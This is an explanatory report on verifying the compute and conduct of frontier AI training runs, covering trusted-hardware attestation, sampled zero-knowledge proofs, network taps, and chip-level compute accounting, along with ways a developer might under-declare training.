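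The protected processor signs the final certificate only if every check has passed. If it checked 10% of the steps, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching a trainer who cheated in 50 of them.

Training language models this way took 4.4–14.9% longer than on an unchecked GPU, whereas training entirely on the protected processor would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long. A processor about nine times slower than the GPU needs roughly 90% of the training time to recheck 10% of the steps, so it can just keep up. When 15% of the steps were checked, the processor fell behind, and the overhead rose to as much as 30%.

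The protocol helps with two problems that ordinary replay doesn't solve. A developer can't hide a month of secret training inside one false step, because the protected processor keeps its own copy of the weights and limits the size of every update. A developer also can't keep making small changes that each fall within the rounding tolerance, because the processor adds any small difference found by a check to a running total and stops the run if the total gets too high. In the GPT-2 tests, a cheating developer had at most a 5% chance of getting more than 9.5 full-size gradients' worth of changes past the tolerance over a whole run.

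Ge and colleagues used one GPU and fine-tuned models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Their protected processor had 512 gigabytes of memory, about a tenth of the size of a Llama 3 checkpoint. Frontier GPUs would also be much more than nine times as fast as a processor. Because the GPUs are unprotected, their operator can read the weights and data. That is acceptable if the developer owns the GPUs, but not if it rents them from a provider it doesn't trust.

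### Custody and rival states

Chip makers designed trusted hardware mainly to resist hostile software, and data centres rely on cages and cameras to keep intruders away from the machines. In an audit, the party under suspicion may control those physical safeguards. Researchers have broken commercial trusted hardware by physical attack, and a provider that colludes with the developer has custody of every machine in the run and months to tamper with them.

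The usual reply is to guard the hardware. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft on agreements between rival states, calls for random inspections and for cameras, sensors or guards from both sides. It also argues that several imperfect defences together may deter a state from cheating, because the state fails if it is caught even once. But it acknowledges that an attacker could practise on copies of the equipment first.

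Guards don't help if the manufacturer is under suspicion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few companies own the designs of all the relevant chips, and that an international audit can't depend on one firm's supply chain. A government could pressure a company in its own country to certify false keys.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makes of hardware and letting each party choose which result to believe. This improves confidence in the result but weakens secrecy, since a flaw in any one machine could expose the model. It also suits a short test better than a training run, because repeating a $100 million run on another company's chips would double the cost, and rounding differences would produce a model with a different hash.

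The working draft proposes that, instead of relying on chips both sides trust, each side use small devices that it trusts itself and let the other side check everything those devices send out. It notes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and have managed only very simple circuits. To repeat a training step, the auditor's small device could use a powerful chip that the auditor doesn't trust. The device would give the chip the inputs but not the claimed result, then make the comparison itself, so a compromised chip couldn't simply return the expected answer.

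*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a more hopeful view of new hardware. It finds that, with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI data centres within a few years. One scheme would install narrow-purpose verification devices in the data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for the confidential analysis.

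### Open designs

If outsiders could study a chip's design, they could rely less on the manufacturer's word. In their list of work still to be done, Baker and colleagues call for thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for measured and secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, which chip makers would then build into leading AI chips. The list also includes a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design.

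OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for one part of trusted hardware, the small security component that anchors a measured boot. Some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. But an open design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip as designed. The working draft cites an experiment in which researchers altered a chip during manufacture without adding parts or changing its layout. Such tampering would be almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

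Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. That includes the time to specify, formally check, manufacture and certify the chips, then install them across whole clusters. They expect open hardware to take longer because countries would first have to agree on the design. They give no detailed schedule to support the estimate, and they are promoting a rival method based on proofs. Their estimate does not necessarily contradict the Oxford report, which is about simpler devices added to existing data centres.

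Commercial demand may speed up some of this work. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use protected hardware to assure users that nobody can read what they send to an AI model, which requires much the same attestation as an audit. But their customers want protection from an operator who might read their data, not from a government that can pressure the chip maker.

### How certificates and proofs fail

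An attestation is a digital signature, so one forged with a stolen key looks exactly like a real one. If someone extracts a chip's signing key, every attestation from that chip becomes doubtful. If the manufacturer's certifying key leaks, the doubt extends to every attestation that depends on it. A public log limits the damage, because someone who steals a key in 2028 can't add an entry dated 2026. But the log can't show whether someone was already using a stolen key in 2026.

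A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on who made or guarded the chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the proof's guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions and that anyone can check it. It fails only if the mathematics or the implementation is wrong, but a bug in a widely used verifier might let through false proofs from many developers. If the bug is only in the checking software, an auditor can fix it and check the old proofs again, and the false ones will fail. Checking attestations again can't separate honest ones from forged ones, so the auditor would have to replay stored checkpoints, if the developer had kept them.

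The two methods also expose the developer's secrets to different risks. A developer can produce a proof on its own machines and send the auditor only the proof. With attestation, it puts its weights on hardware in someone else's data center, and if the protection breaks and the weights leak, issuing a new certificate won't undo the leak.

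## Could sampling bring zero-knowledge proofs to frontier scale?

A complete proof of a frontier run would cost billions of dollars, and replaying a sample of steps exposes the weights to whoever does it. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed combining sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer records fingerprints of the whole run as it happens, and later proves that a random sample of the recorded numbers is correct. The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. They have measured a few of the parts but have not built the whole system.

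### What the developer records

Before training, the developer writes a *training specification*, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists every forward and backward operation in every layer, the size of each matrix, the number format, the order of additions, the optimiser, the random seeds and how the GPUs exchange data. The developer keeps the specification private and gives the auditor only its hash, as part of the opening commitment that also covers the dataset and the initial weights.

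The proof checker, the program that checks the run, is public. It reads the specification as a private input and works through the operations listed there, so the same program can check any model built from operations it supports. The zkVM proves that the checker ran correctly, so the auditor can inspect the checker's code instead of the developer's. This design would also keep the architecture hidden, which most earlier systems, including FlashProve, reveal.

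Developers write their training code in PyTorch or JAX, though, and no tool yet converts that code into a specification. A mistake in such a tool could make an honest developer fail the audit, but it wouldn't let a dishonest one pass.

During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tensors (blocks of numbers) in every layer at every step. These are the layer's input and output, and four tensors from inside the attention calculation. The developer publishes the roots in a chain, where each link includes a hash of the one before. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a batch of 2,048 tokens produces about 35 gigabytes to hash. A real Llama 3 step had nearly 8,000 times as many tokens, but the work was spread over 16,384 GPUs, so each would have about 17 gigabytes to hash. At the hashing speed the researchers assume, that would take about 0.2 seconds of a six-second step, and the GPU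 can do it while training continues.

### A witness on the cables

The developer could invent all these roots, so the design has the auditor install *network taps*, passive devices that copy the traffic on the cables between servers, hash it, and keep only a Merkle root. In a later check, the developer's recorded numbers must match what crossed the cable at the time. A match shows only that the numbers crossed the cable, so the sampled proofs still have to show that they are correct.

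The taps use the hash function SHA-256, which chips can compute very fast. The developer's GPUs use Poseidon, a hash function designed for proof systems, because checking one Merkle path inside a proof takes about 1,500 constraints (the equations that make up the proof) with Poseidon and about 150,000 with SHA-256. Ordinary hardware computes Poseidon too slowly for the taps to keep up with a network.

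Even SHA-256 is hard to compute fast enough for a tap, which has to handle at least 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, can hash about 10 gigabytes per second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would accept such cards for now, with attestation to show which software the cards run. In the long term they want taps with open hardware, which nobody has yet built for this speed.

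Taps are ordinary equipment elsewhere. Deutsche Börse used 60 tapping devices to monitor traffic at its Frankfurt exchange, according to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* by Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya also relies on taps, but places them mainly on the cables that connect a group of machines to the outside. The links between GPUs carry far more data and are harder and more expensive to tap. For training, Cankaya expects an auditor would have to either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or capture random samples of the internal traffic. Engineers are still testing whether passive splitters work at the speeds of these links.

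Someone also has to work out which bytes on the cable belong to which number in a tensor. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, cuts tensors into chunks and often sends partial sums instead of finished values. The layout depends on NCCL's settings, and Nvidia doesn't guarantee it will stay the same. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this matching the central open engineering problem for their network evidence.

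Each tap hashes the traffic with a secret key, and their security analysis also assumes that this key stays safe on the developer's side and in the tap. The auditor must not know the key, because an auditor who had it could test guesses about the traffic. The analysis doesn't cover a developer who colludes with the tap's operator or breaks into the tap. That is a serious gap if the developer and the provider are working together, since the tap sits in the provider's building.

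### One challenge, from request to proof

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate a challenge with a two-layer network, with each layer on its own machine. Suppose that at step 700, machine 1 multiplies the input row (2, 3) by the weight column (4, −1) and gets 2 × 4 + 3 × (−1) = 5. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the machine sends 5 to machine 2. The developer publishes roots for the inputs, outputs and activations, and the tap records a root for the message.

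1. After these roots are fixed, the auditor asks for one entry of machine 1's output at step 700.
2. The developer loads the saved weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs, and collects the row, the column and both 5s, with their Merkle paths. The zkVM treats all of these as unverified hints.
3. Inside the zkVM, the proof checker hashes the private specification and compares the result with the opening commitment.
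4. It checks that the row belongs to the committed inputs and the column to the committed weights.
5. It recalculates the sum in the declared order, with the declared rounding, and checks that the result is in the committed output.
6. It looks up 5 in a table that lists the activation function's value for each of the 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers, and checks the answer against the committed activations.
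7. It uses the specification to work out where this number should appear in the message to machine 2, and checks that the tap recorded a 5 there.
8. The zkVM produces a proof that every check passed. The auditor verifies it in milliseconds and compares the roots in it with the published chain and the tap's record.

The auditor never sees the row, the column or the 5. A real challenge covers thousands of entries at once.

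The proof covers the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic. A special circuit in the zkVM splits each number into three whole numbers (its sign, exponent and significant digits) and checks that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded them according to the floating-point standard. For example, the 32-bit format rounds an exact result of 16,777,217 to 16,777,216, so only the rounded answer passes. The researchers estimate that one multiply-add takes about 90 constraints. Without the circuit, the zkVM would need about 1,000 processor instructions for the same operation.

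That estimate assumes standard rounding and products added one at a time. GPUs differ in both respects, so engineers would have to design a separate circuit for each GPU type and test it against the chip.

### The opening proof and the running limit

The audit starts with an *opening proof*, which the researchers call a genesis proof. It links the opening commitment to real computation. After the developer publishes its commitment, the auditor picks random positions in the dataset. The developer runs one training step on those examples, starting from the initial weights. It then proves that the examples came from the committed dataset, that the step followed the specification, and that the resulting weights form the first link of the chain. The developer couldn't have prepared the step in advance because it didn't know which examples the auditor would choose. The proof shows that the developer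 can run the step described in the specification, but it doesn't cover later steps.

Step proofs cover a sample of those later steps. The root of one layer's output must equal the root of the next layer's input. This match links the layers, so the developer can prove them separately on different GPUs and merge the results into a single proof of about 200 kilobytes.

The cost estimate includes only 81 terabytes of storage, enough for the weights from the last 100 steps, or ten minutes of training at Llama 3's pace. It leaves out the optimiser's running averages, which the developer needs to repeat an update. If the auditor picks steps only after the run has ended, the developer faces the same storage problem as with replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe auditing the run in short windows, with a new secret seed for each, but acknowledge that their security bound doesn't apply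 to that version.

The developer can also commit in advance to limits, such as a maximum amount of compute. Each step proof then includes a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max

Here F_step is the number of FLOP per step according to the private specification. With 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step and a limit of 10²⁵, the total would pass the limit at step 256,411, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof for that step or any later one. The auditor would learn, without seeing the specification, that the declared run stayed within the limit. Each proof would need one extra addition and one extra comparison. The same method could limit the number of steps, or the share of the training data that a public classifier flags as forbidden.

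Most steps have no proof, so the checker can't really pass a running total of computation from each step to the next. If every step has the same declared amount of computation, the checker can instead multiply that amount by the number of steps. With either method, the total includes only the computation in the declared steps.

### The price of one sampled step

The cost calculation uses the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B and a batch of 2,048 tokens. One of the matrix products in each layer computes the queries for attention. Every number in its output is a sum of 16,384 products. The backward pass adds two related matrix products, with sums of 16,384 and 2,048 terms. Checking one entry from each of the three takes 34,816 multiply-adds, and the auditor samples 4,605 entries from each:

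4,605 × 34,816 × 90 ≈ 1.44 × 10¹⁰ constraints

With the rest of the layer included, the total is about 2.1 × 10¹¹ constraints, or 2.6 × 10¹³ for 126 layers. If each GPU proves a million constraints per second, 1,024 GPUs would take about seven hours and cost about $14,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints per multiply-add | 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50 to 150 |
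| Proving speed per GPU | 1 million constraints per second | Assumption based on an existing zkVM, possibly optimistic |
| One sampled step | 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, $14,000 | Calculated from the two figures above |
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on eight GPUs with a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program; a simpler one added 1.6–3.3% |
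| Storage | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| All sampled proofs | 0.33% of the training budget | Estimate for one mix of challenges |
| Total | 2–10% | Mostly the measured slowdown, extrapolated to a far larger run |

The range for the multiply-add alone means a sampled step could cost from $8,000 to $24,000. The total doesn't include the cost of the taps or the people who install and guard them.

For a $100 million run, the 0.33% comes to $326,000. That pays for 10,000 checks of single operations at up to $12 each, 500 of one layer in one direction, 100 of six-layer chains, and ten of full steps.

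A bigger problem is the batch size, because a Llama 3 step used 16 million tokens instead of 2,048. This doesn't affect most checks, since the auditor takes the same number of samples from a larger matrix. But each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, so a sampled step would need about 220 times as many constraints and cost about $3 million. The auditor could check a random slice of 2,048 tokens instead, but that would cover only one of the nearly 8,000 slices in each step.

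Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below Baker and colleagues' estimate of 5 × 10⁵. Their figure is for recording a run and proving a sample of it, while the estimate is for proving everything, so the overhead is low because nearly all of the run is left unproved. Training on 2,048 tokens takes about 12 seconds of one GPU's time, but the sampled proof of that work takes over 7,000 GPU-hours, about two million times as long. At FlashProve's rate, a complete proof of all 16 million tokens in a step would cost $6,000 to $8,000, though only for training in integers.

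### What the samples can miss

If 1% of the entries in a tensor are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 samples miss them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Smaller errors are much more likely to pass:

| Share of entries altered | Chance of escaping 4,605 samples |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| One token's values in a batch of 2,048 | 11% |
| 0.01% | 63% |

To catch an error in 0.1% of the output as reliably as one in 1%, the auditor would need ten times as many samples and about ten times the work. Attention is less well protected because it gets only 500 samples. The GPU never stores attention's intermediate results, so the checker has to recompute them for every sample. An error in 1% of the attention output would escape detection about 0.7% of the time.

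The taps don't expose small changes of this kind, because the altered numbers are what crossed the cable. The later layers don't expose them either, because the GPUs compute those layers correctly from the altered numbers.

The auditor also has to pick the right steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a run of 100,000 steps. The next table gives the chance that the full-step proofs never touch a false step:

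| Full-step proofs | Cost | Chance of missing all false steps if 1% are false | Chance of missing a single false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $140,000 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 100 | $1.4 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 459 | $6.4 million | 1% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | $14 million | 0.004% | 99% |
| 100,000 | $1.4 billion | 0% | 0% |

The security analysis uses 1,000 sampled steps, but the price of $326,000 covers only ten, so an auditor can't get the strong guarantee at that price. Sampling 1,000 full steps would cost 14% of the training budget, on top of the 2–10%. The prices also assume the small batch of 2,048 tokens.

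The cheaper challenges in the mix help if an entire step is false. If 1% of steps were false, about 100 of the 10,000 single-operation checks would fall in a false step. But a cheating developer may need to falsify only one operation in a step and can record the rest truthfully. A step in this model has more than 2,600 matrix products. If the developer falsified one of them in 1% of the steps, the whole $326,000 audit would have only about a 17% chance of checking a falsified product.

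An auditor with a specific suspicion can do much better. A developer that trains on an undeclared batch has to break the link between the dataset and the first layer. Checking that link in 460 random steps would cost a few thousand dollars and be 99% likely to catch a developer who did this in 1% of the steps. The design therefore works much better for narrow questions, where the auditor knows which link a cheat would have to break, than as a general assurance that nobody tampered with the run.

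### Why the PCP theorem doesn't cover the gap

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues invoke the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem to support the idea that random local checks can verify a whole run. Roughly, the theorem holds that if a computer can efficiently check a proof of some statement, the prover can rewrite that proof so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the statement is false, the verifier rejects the proof at least half the time, whatever the prover wrote.

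The guarantee depends on the format. Suppose a run has four steps and only step 3 has an error. A verifier who checks one random step has a 1 in 4 chance of finding it. In a run of 100,000 steps with a single error, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

A polynomial of degree 3, modulo 101, can encode the four errors as its values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Such a polynomial can be zero at no more than three points. This one is zero at 1, 2 and 4, so it is nonzero at the other 98 of the 101 possible points. A verifier who reads its value at one random point now finds the error 97% of the time. A real PCP also needs tests to confirm that the prover wrote down a genuine polynomial and derived it from the computation.

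In the sampling design, the developer commits to the raw numbers of the run, so a single false step is still only one in 100,000. To get the theorem's guarantee, the developer would have to encode the whole run, which means doing the work of a full proof. The zkVM uses an encoding that descends from PCPs, but it protects only the proof checker's work on the sampled values and has no effect on unsampled steps.

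The formal appendix of the same paper is consistent with this. It defines one statement about the entire run and a weaker one about the sampled parts, and the bound connecting them includes the chance of missing a false step. According to the appendix, the chance of catching a single false step is roughly the number of sampled steps divided by the total number of steps.

### Runs that the design doesn't yet fit

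Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider proving the backward pass the riskiest. Nobody has done this for a full language model in a GPU's own floating-point format. VeriLoRA's proofs cover only LoRA fine-tuning in integer arithmetic, and according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, they take about 1,000 times as long as an ordinary training step. Peigné-Lefebvre's team aims to prove the backward pass of a model with at least a million parameters, with gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. A million parameters is about 400,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B has. If even a proof at that size turned out to be impossible, the team would have to redesign the protocol.

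The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses the experts for each token during training, so the specification can't list in advance which multiplications will happen. The developer would have to commit to every choice, prove that the router picked the experts with the highest scores, and declare a rule for ties. The traffic between machines would also depend on these choices, so it would be harder to match to the tensors.

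This excludes many of the largest known models, which are mixtures of experts. They include DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, Kimi K2, with about a trillion, and Llama 4 Maverick. Companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how many of the frontier runs of 2026 are dense.

Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because the model generates much of its own training data. The proof would have to show that each piece of text came from the current model with a committed random seed, and that the reward followed the declared rule. The researchers would start with mathematics and programming, where a short program can often check whether an answer is correct. If another model assigns the rewards, the auditor would have to check how the developer trained that model too. According to the researchers, pre-training, the initial training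 on text, still uses more compute than any other stage, but they acknowledge that reinforcement learning matters more and more for what frontier models can do. A proof that covers only pre-training would verify the base model, not the version that a company releases.

Some large runs now span several data centres. Different organisations may control the links between them, so the auditor might not be able to tap them all. The auditor would also have to combine records from sites whose clocks don't agree exactly.

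Even in a single data centre, the taps capture only the traffic between servers, so they miss the tensor-parallel traffic between GPUs in the same server. The researchers suggest that GPUs could hash this traffic in their protected mode. Current chips don't support this, and the auditor would have to trust the chip maker again, which the design is meant to avoid.

The industry is also moving toward 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, which would need new proof circuits because the current ones are for 16-bit numbers with 32-bit sums.

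Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard the kinds of training their design doesn't yet cover as extensions of it. That seems plausible for mixture-of-experts models, where most of the extra checks resemble existing ones. It is less convincing for traffic inside a server, where the auditor has no independent evidence. The design best fits a dense model pre-trained in one place with 16-bit numbers, like Meta's 2024 Llama 3 model, but a frontier run in 2026 may well combine several of the features it doesn't cover. Even the Llama 3 run used tensor parallelism, so the taps would have missed some of its traffic.

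### Work since June 2026

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no prototype of the whole design and no published rebuttal. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a successful grant application on Manifund, describes plans by one of the three researchers (apparently Wang) to design protocols, attack them, and formalise them in languages such as Lean, while colleagues build the prototypes. The work starts with limits on pre-training compute. If the project fails, the applicant thinks the most likely reason is that secure protocols cost too much and affordable ones are open to attack. The gap between 1,000 sampled steps and ten already illustrates this problem.

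In Cankaya's competing plan, taps would still record hashes and the auditor would still choose samples later, but isolated machines under guard would replay the samples. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as only a "tentative plan B", partly because reproducing a GPU's rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. Replay would also be much cheaper, at under $100 for a whole Llama 3 step of 16 million tokens, compared with $14,000 for a sampled proof of 2,048 tokens. With a proof, however, the developer never has to put its weights on a machine it doesn't control.

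Other researchers are focusing first on verifying how finished models are run. *AViD Workshop 2026* discusses proofs of inference at length and lists evidence about training compute as a direction for future research. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) sees growing interest in a system that would let monitored chips run only approved models. Such a system could support a complete pause on training. Lui calls verifying training "arguably more technically demanding", but points out that it would let some training continue under agreed limits.

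## Does a valid proof show that no further compute was used?

Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵, and proves every step of it. The auditor checks and accepts the proof. The developer then copies the final weights to a second cluster, trains them for another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and uses the resulting model inside the company. At the rate Meta reached with Llama 3, the declared run would take 16 days and the undeclared one 53. The proof remains valid because it covers only the declared run, which happened as stated.

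A training proof connects the committed starting weights, data and final weights. It doesn't cover what else the developer's machines did or what happened to the final weights afterwards. The running compute limit that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would build into each step proof doesn't help, because a developer has no reason to prove the steps it is hiding.

The start of a run is easier to verify than the end. A public seed for the initial weights rules out earlier training, but anyone who has the final weights can train them further. Proofs of inference tied to the committed final weights would stop the developer from selling the further-trained model under the declared one's name. They wouldn't reveal the extra training in this example, because the developer keeps the stronger model for internal use.

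### The same weights at a different cost

Even for the declared run alone, the final weights don't determine how many operations the chips performed. To save memory, many developers discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Doing this for the whole model adds a second forward pass, so training takes 8 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6. The final weights are the same, but a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations on the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) distinguishes these "hardware operations" from "model FLOPs", the operations the algorithm requires. A compute limit has to specify which of the two it applies to.

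Discarded work can add much more undeclared compute. A developer could train ten versions of the model with different random seeds, keep the best one, and prove only that run. It would have used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declared a tenth of that.

The provider can also use less compute than declared, which matters to a customer who pays for computation. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 cuts each matrix into four blocks and multiplies two matrices with seven block products instead of eight. The provider could use this method and still bill for eight products. It could also deliver a copy of the result from an identical run it had already done for someone else, and bill for the whole run.

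Bit-exact records close some of these gaps. Strassen's method adds and subtracts blocks before multiplying them, which changes the rounding, so its results would usually differ from a record made with the declared order of additions. Bit-exact records can't reveal copied results, because a copy matches the original exactly. ZkAudit sets the data order with public random numbers after the commitment, which makes results from earlier runs useless. This also makes discarded runs easier to notice, since each new attempt needs a new public commitment and the auditor can ask what happened to the others. A developer could still experiment privately before making its first commitment.

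### Four checks for an under-declared run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that each way of exceeding the declared compute leaves a specific trace. Their checks use the published record of the run and, to varying degrees, the network taps between servers.

A developer could train a wider model than it declared. The position of each weight in the Merkle tree depends on the shape of its matrix, so the opening proof for a single weight can reveal the wrong shape. For example, if the developer declares a matrix with four columns but uses one with six, the first entry of the second row will be at position 7 instead of position 5. This check doesn't need the taps, but it covers only the weights that the developer committed to. If the developer commits to a small model and trains a larger one beside it, the auditor needs the taps to notice the extra traffic.

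Suppose the developer declares an 80-layer model but trains one with 100 layers. The published record ends at layer 80, but the model computed its loss from the output of layer 100. A proof that covers the last recorded layer and the loss will fail, and so will one that compares the gradient at layer 80 with the gradient the specification implies. Neither proof needs the taps. The taps may also reveal the extra layers, because a deeper model usually sends more data between servers, but they would miss any extra traffic that stays inside one server.

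**More data.** If the developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to, only 1/α of the recorded steps can use committed data. The auditor asks the developer to open the inputs of Q randomly chosen steps and show that they belong to the committed dataset. Each opening passes with probability 1/α, so the auditor detects the extra data with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

| Data used, compared with the declared amount | Openings for 99% detection |
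|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 |
| 2 times | 7 |
| 1.1 times | 49 |
| 1.01 times | 463 |

A developer who declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 11% more data to reach 10²⁵. The auditor would need 44 openings to detect the extra data with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan for about ten, which would detect it about 65% of the time. The openings come from the published record, so the auditor relies on the sampled proofs and the taps to show that the record describes what the GPUs processed.

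To check for extra training steps, the auditor can use the taps to count gradient exchanges, which occur between servers at every step of a large run. The auditor then compares the total with the number of steps in the published record. This requires no cryptographic proof, but it depends entirely on the taps, which must cover every relevant link for the whole run. An honest run may also fail a simple count, because after a breakdown the developer has to return to the last checkpoint and repeat some steps. If the training is bit-exact, the repeated steps should produce the same traffic hashes, so the auditor could tell them apart from new ones.

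Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the four checks together would cost $15,000–25,000, compared with $7–14 million for proving 500 to 1,000 full steps. They caution that a formal analysis might still find cases the checks miss.

The overhead is low because the checks cover only extra work done within a recorded run, on machines with taps. The developer in the example would pass all four checks because it did its extra training on another cluster after the record ended. Its model has the declared shape, every opened batch belongs to the committed dataset, and the number of exchanges matches the number of steps.

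### From declared runs to all the chips

To rule out extra training, an auditor has to start from the hardware. In compute accounting, the auditor establishes how many AI chips a developer controls and what each of them did, then checks that the declared runs and other legitimate uses account for nearly all of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues prefer this to accounting for electricity, which has many other uses, or for data and algorithms, which are easier to hide because they take up so little physical space.

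They divide the verification of large-scale AI into four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What the auditor verifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared uses of compute are accurate | The run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP took place as described |
| 1.B | The declared uses comply with the rules | A run of that size is allowed |
| 2.A | Known clusters have no large undeclared uses | The developer didn't continue training on another cluster that the auditor knows about |
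| 2.B | There are no large undeclared clusters | The developer didn't continue on a cluster that the auditor has never heard of |

A training proof covers 1.A and can help with 1.B. It helps with 2.A only by showing how much of the known chips' work went into the declared run. For 2.B, the auditor has to look for both standalone hidden data centres and undeclared clusters inside known ones.

A developer who wants to cheat will violate whichever subgoal it is least likely to be caught on. Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the chance of detecting one on the weakest subgoal, so making the training proof stronger adds little if the auditor can't find a second cluster. A developer could also combine violations that are each too small to notice, such as by using some spare time on a known cluster and some on a hidden one. To allow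 for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting each subgoal's threshold at, say, half the overall threshold.

### Snapshots, transcripts and chip tracking

Much of this approach goes back to Shavit's 2023 proposal for showing that no forbidden training run had happened, partly by establishing which runs had. The proposal has three parts.

In the first, the chips' built-in software copies the model weights in memory at random times and stores a hash of them where the developer can't alter it. The times have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each copy. For the calculations, Shavit assumes that each chip makes a copy about once every ten days.

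In the second, the developer keeps a *training transcript* for every run, with the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. For each hash of weights from a chip, it must provide a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides then check the transcript by repeating parts of the training while keeping the data and weights private. In the example, a chip in the second cluster would have stored a hash of weights that no declared step produced. The developer would have to reveal the continued run, invent a false transcript that passed this check, or refuse to answer, which Shavit would treat as a sign of guilt.

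In the third part, the auditor tracks the chips from the factory onwards and inspects a random sample of them. The inspection confirms that the developer still has the chip, collects the hashes, and looks for physical tampering. The number of inspections follows from the spot-check formula. If a share q of the developer's chips took part in a year-long forbidden run, and each had a probability r of storing a hash during the monitoring period, the number of inspections per year needed to catch at least one with probability p is

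n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qr)

A run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take a year on 314 H100s at full speed. For a developer with 100,000 chips, q is 0.314%. With a monitoring period of 30 days, r is about 95%, and the auditor needs 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. With 10 million chips to monitor, the auditor needs about 77,000. Shavit forecast 232,000 inspections a year for the whole world, assuming chips three times as fast, so that a cheat could use fewer of them. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit's assumption of 10 million chips worldwide now looks low, since Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite.

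Shavit acknowledges gaps in the scheme. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find these chips. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the built-in software cannot easily distinguish from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer allowed the auditor to monitor.

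These unmonitored chips matter most near a legal threshold. In the example, the developer needs only another 10²⁴ FLOP to cross the threshold, which about 80 H100s could supply in a year at Meta's rate. Baker and colleagues design their system for thousands of chips working for several months, so it could easily miss 80. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, partly because a model improves slowly with additional compute, so missing a smaller violation may do little harm. This margin is reasonable if the aim is to prevent dangerous models, but it is less helpful to a regulator deciding whether a company has exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

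### What the provider's records can show

To bill customers, a cloud provider has to record which machines each customer rented and for how long. If the provider is honest, these records are evidence from a source other than the developer.

At Meta's rate of 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 6.25 million GPU-hours. An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so it could perform up to 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same GPU-hours. The bill therefore can't show that the developer stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it rules out another 3 × 10²⁵ on the same rented machines. If the developer had rented fewer than 2.8 million GPU-hours in total and had no chips of its own, the auditor wouldn't need a proof to know that it couldn't have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

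Suppose instead that the bill shows 10 million GPU-hours. The developer has to explain the extra 3.75 million, which could have gone to many innocent uses, such as failed runs, small experiments and serving customers. The developer could also say that the declared run was slow. At 250 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, the same run would take 10 million GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues list an unnecessarily slow workload as one sign of hidden computation, so the auditor could test this explanation by timing a few replayed steps on similar machines. But the same researchers also list predicting the best speed for a given workload and cluster as an unsolved problem.

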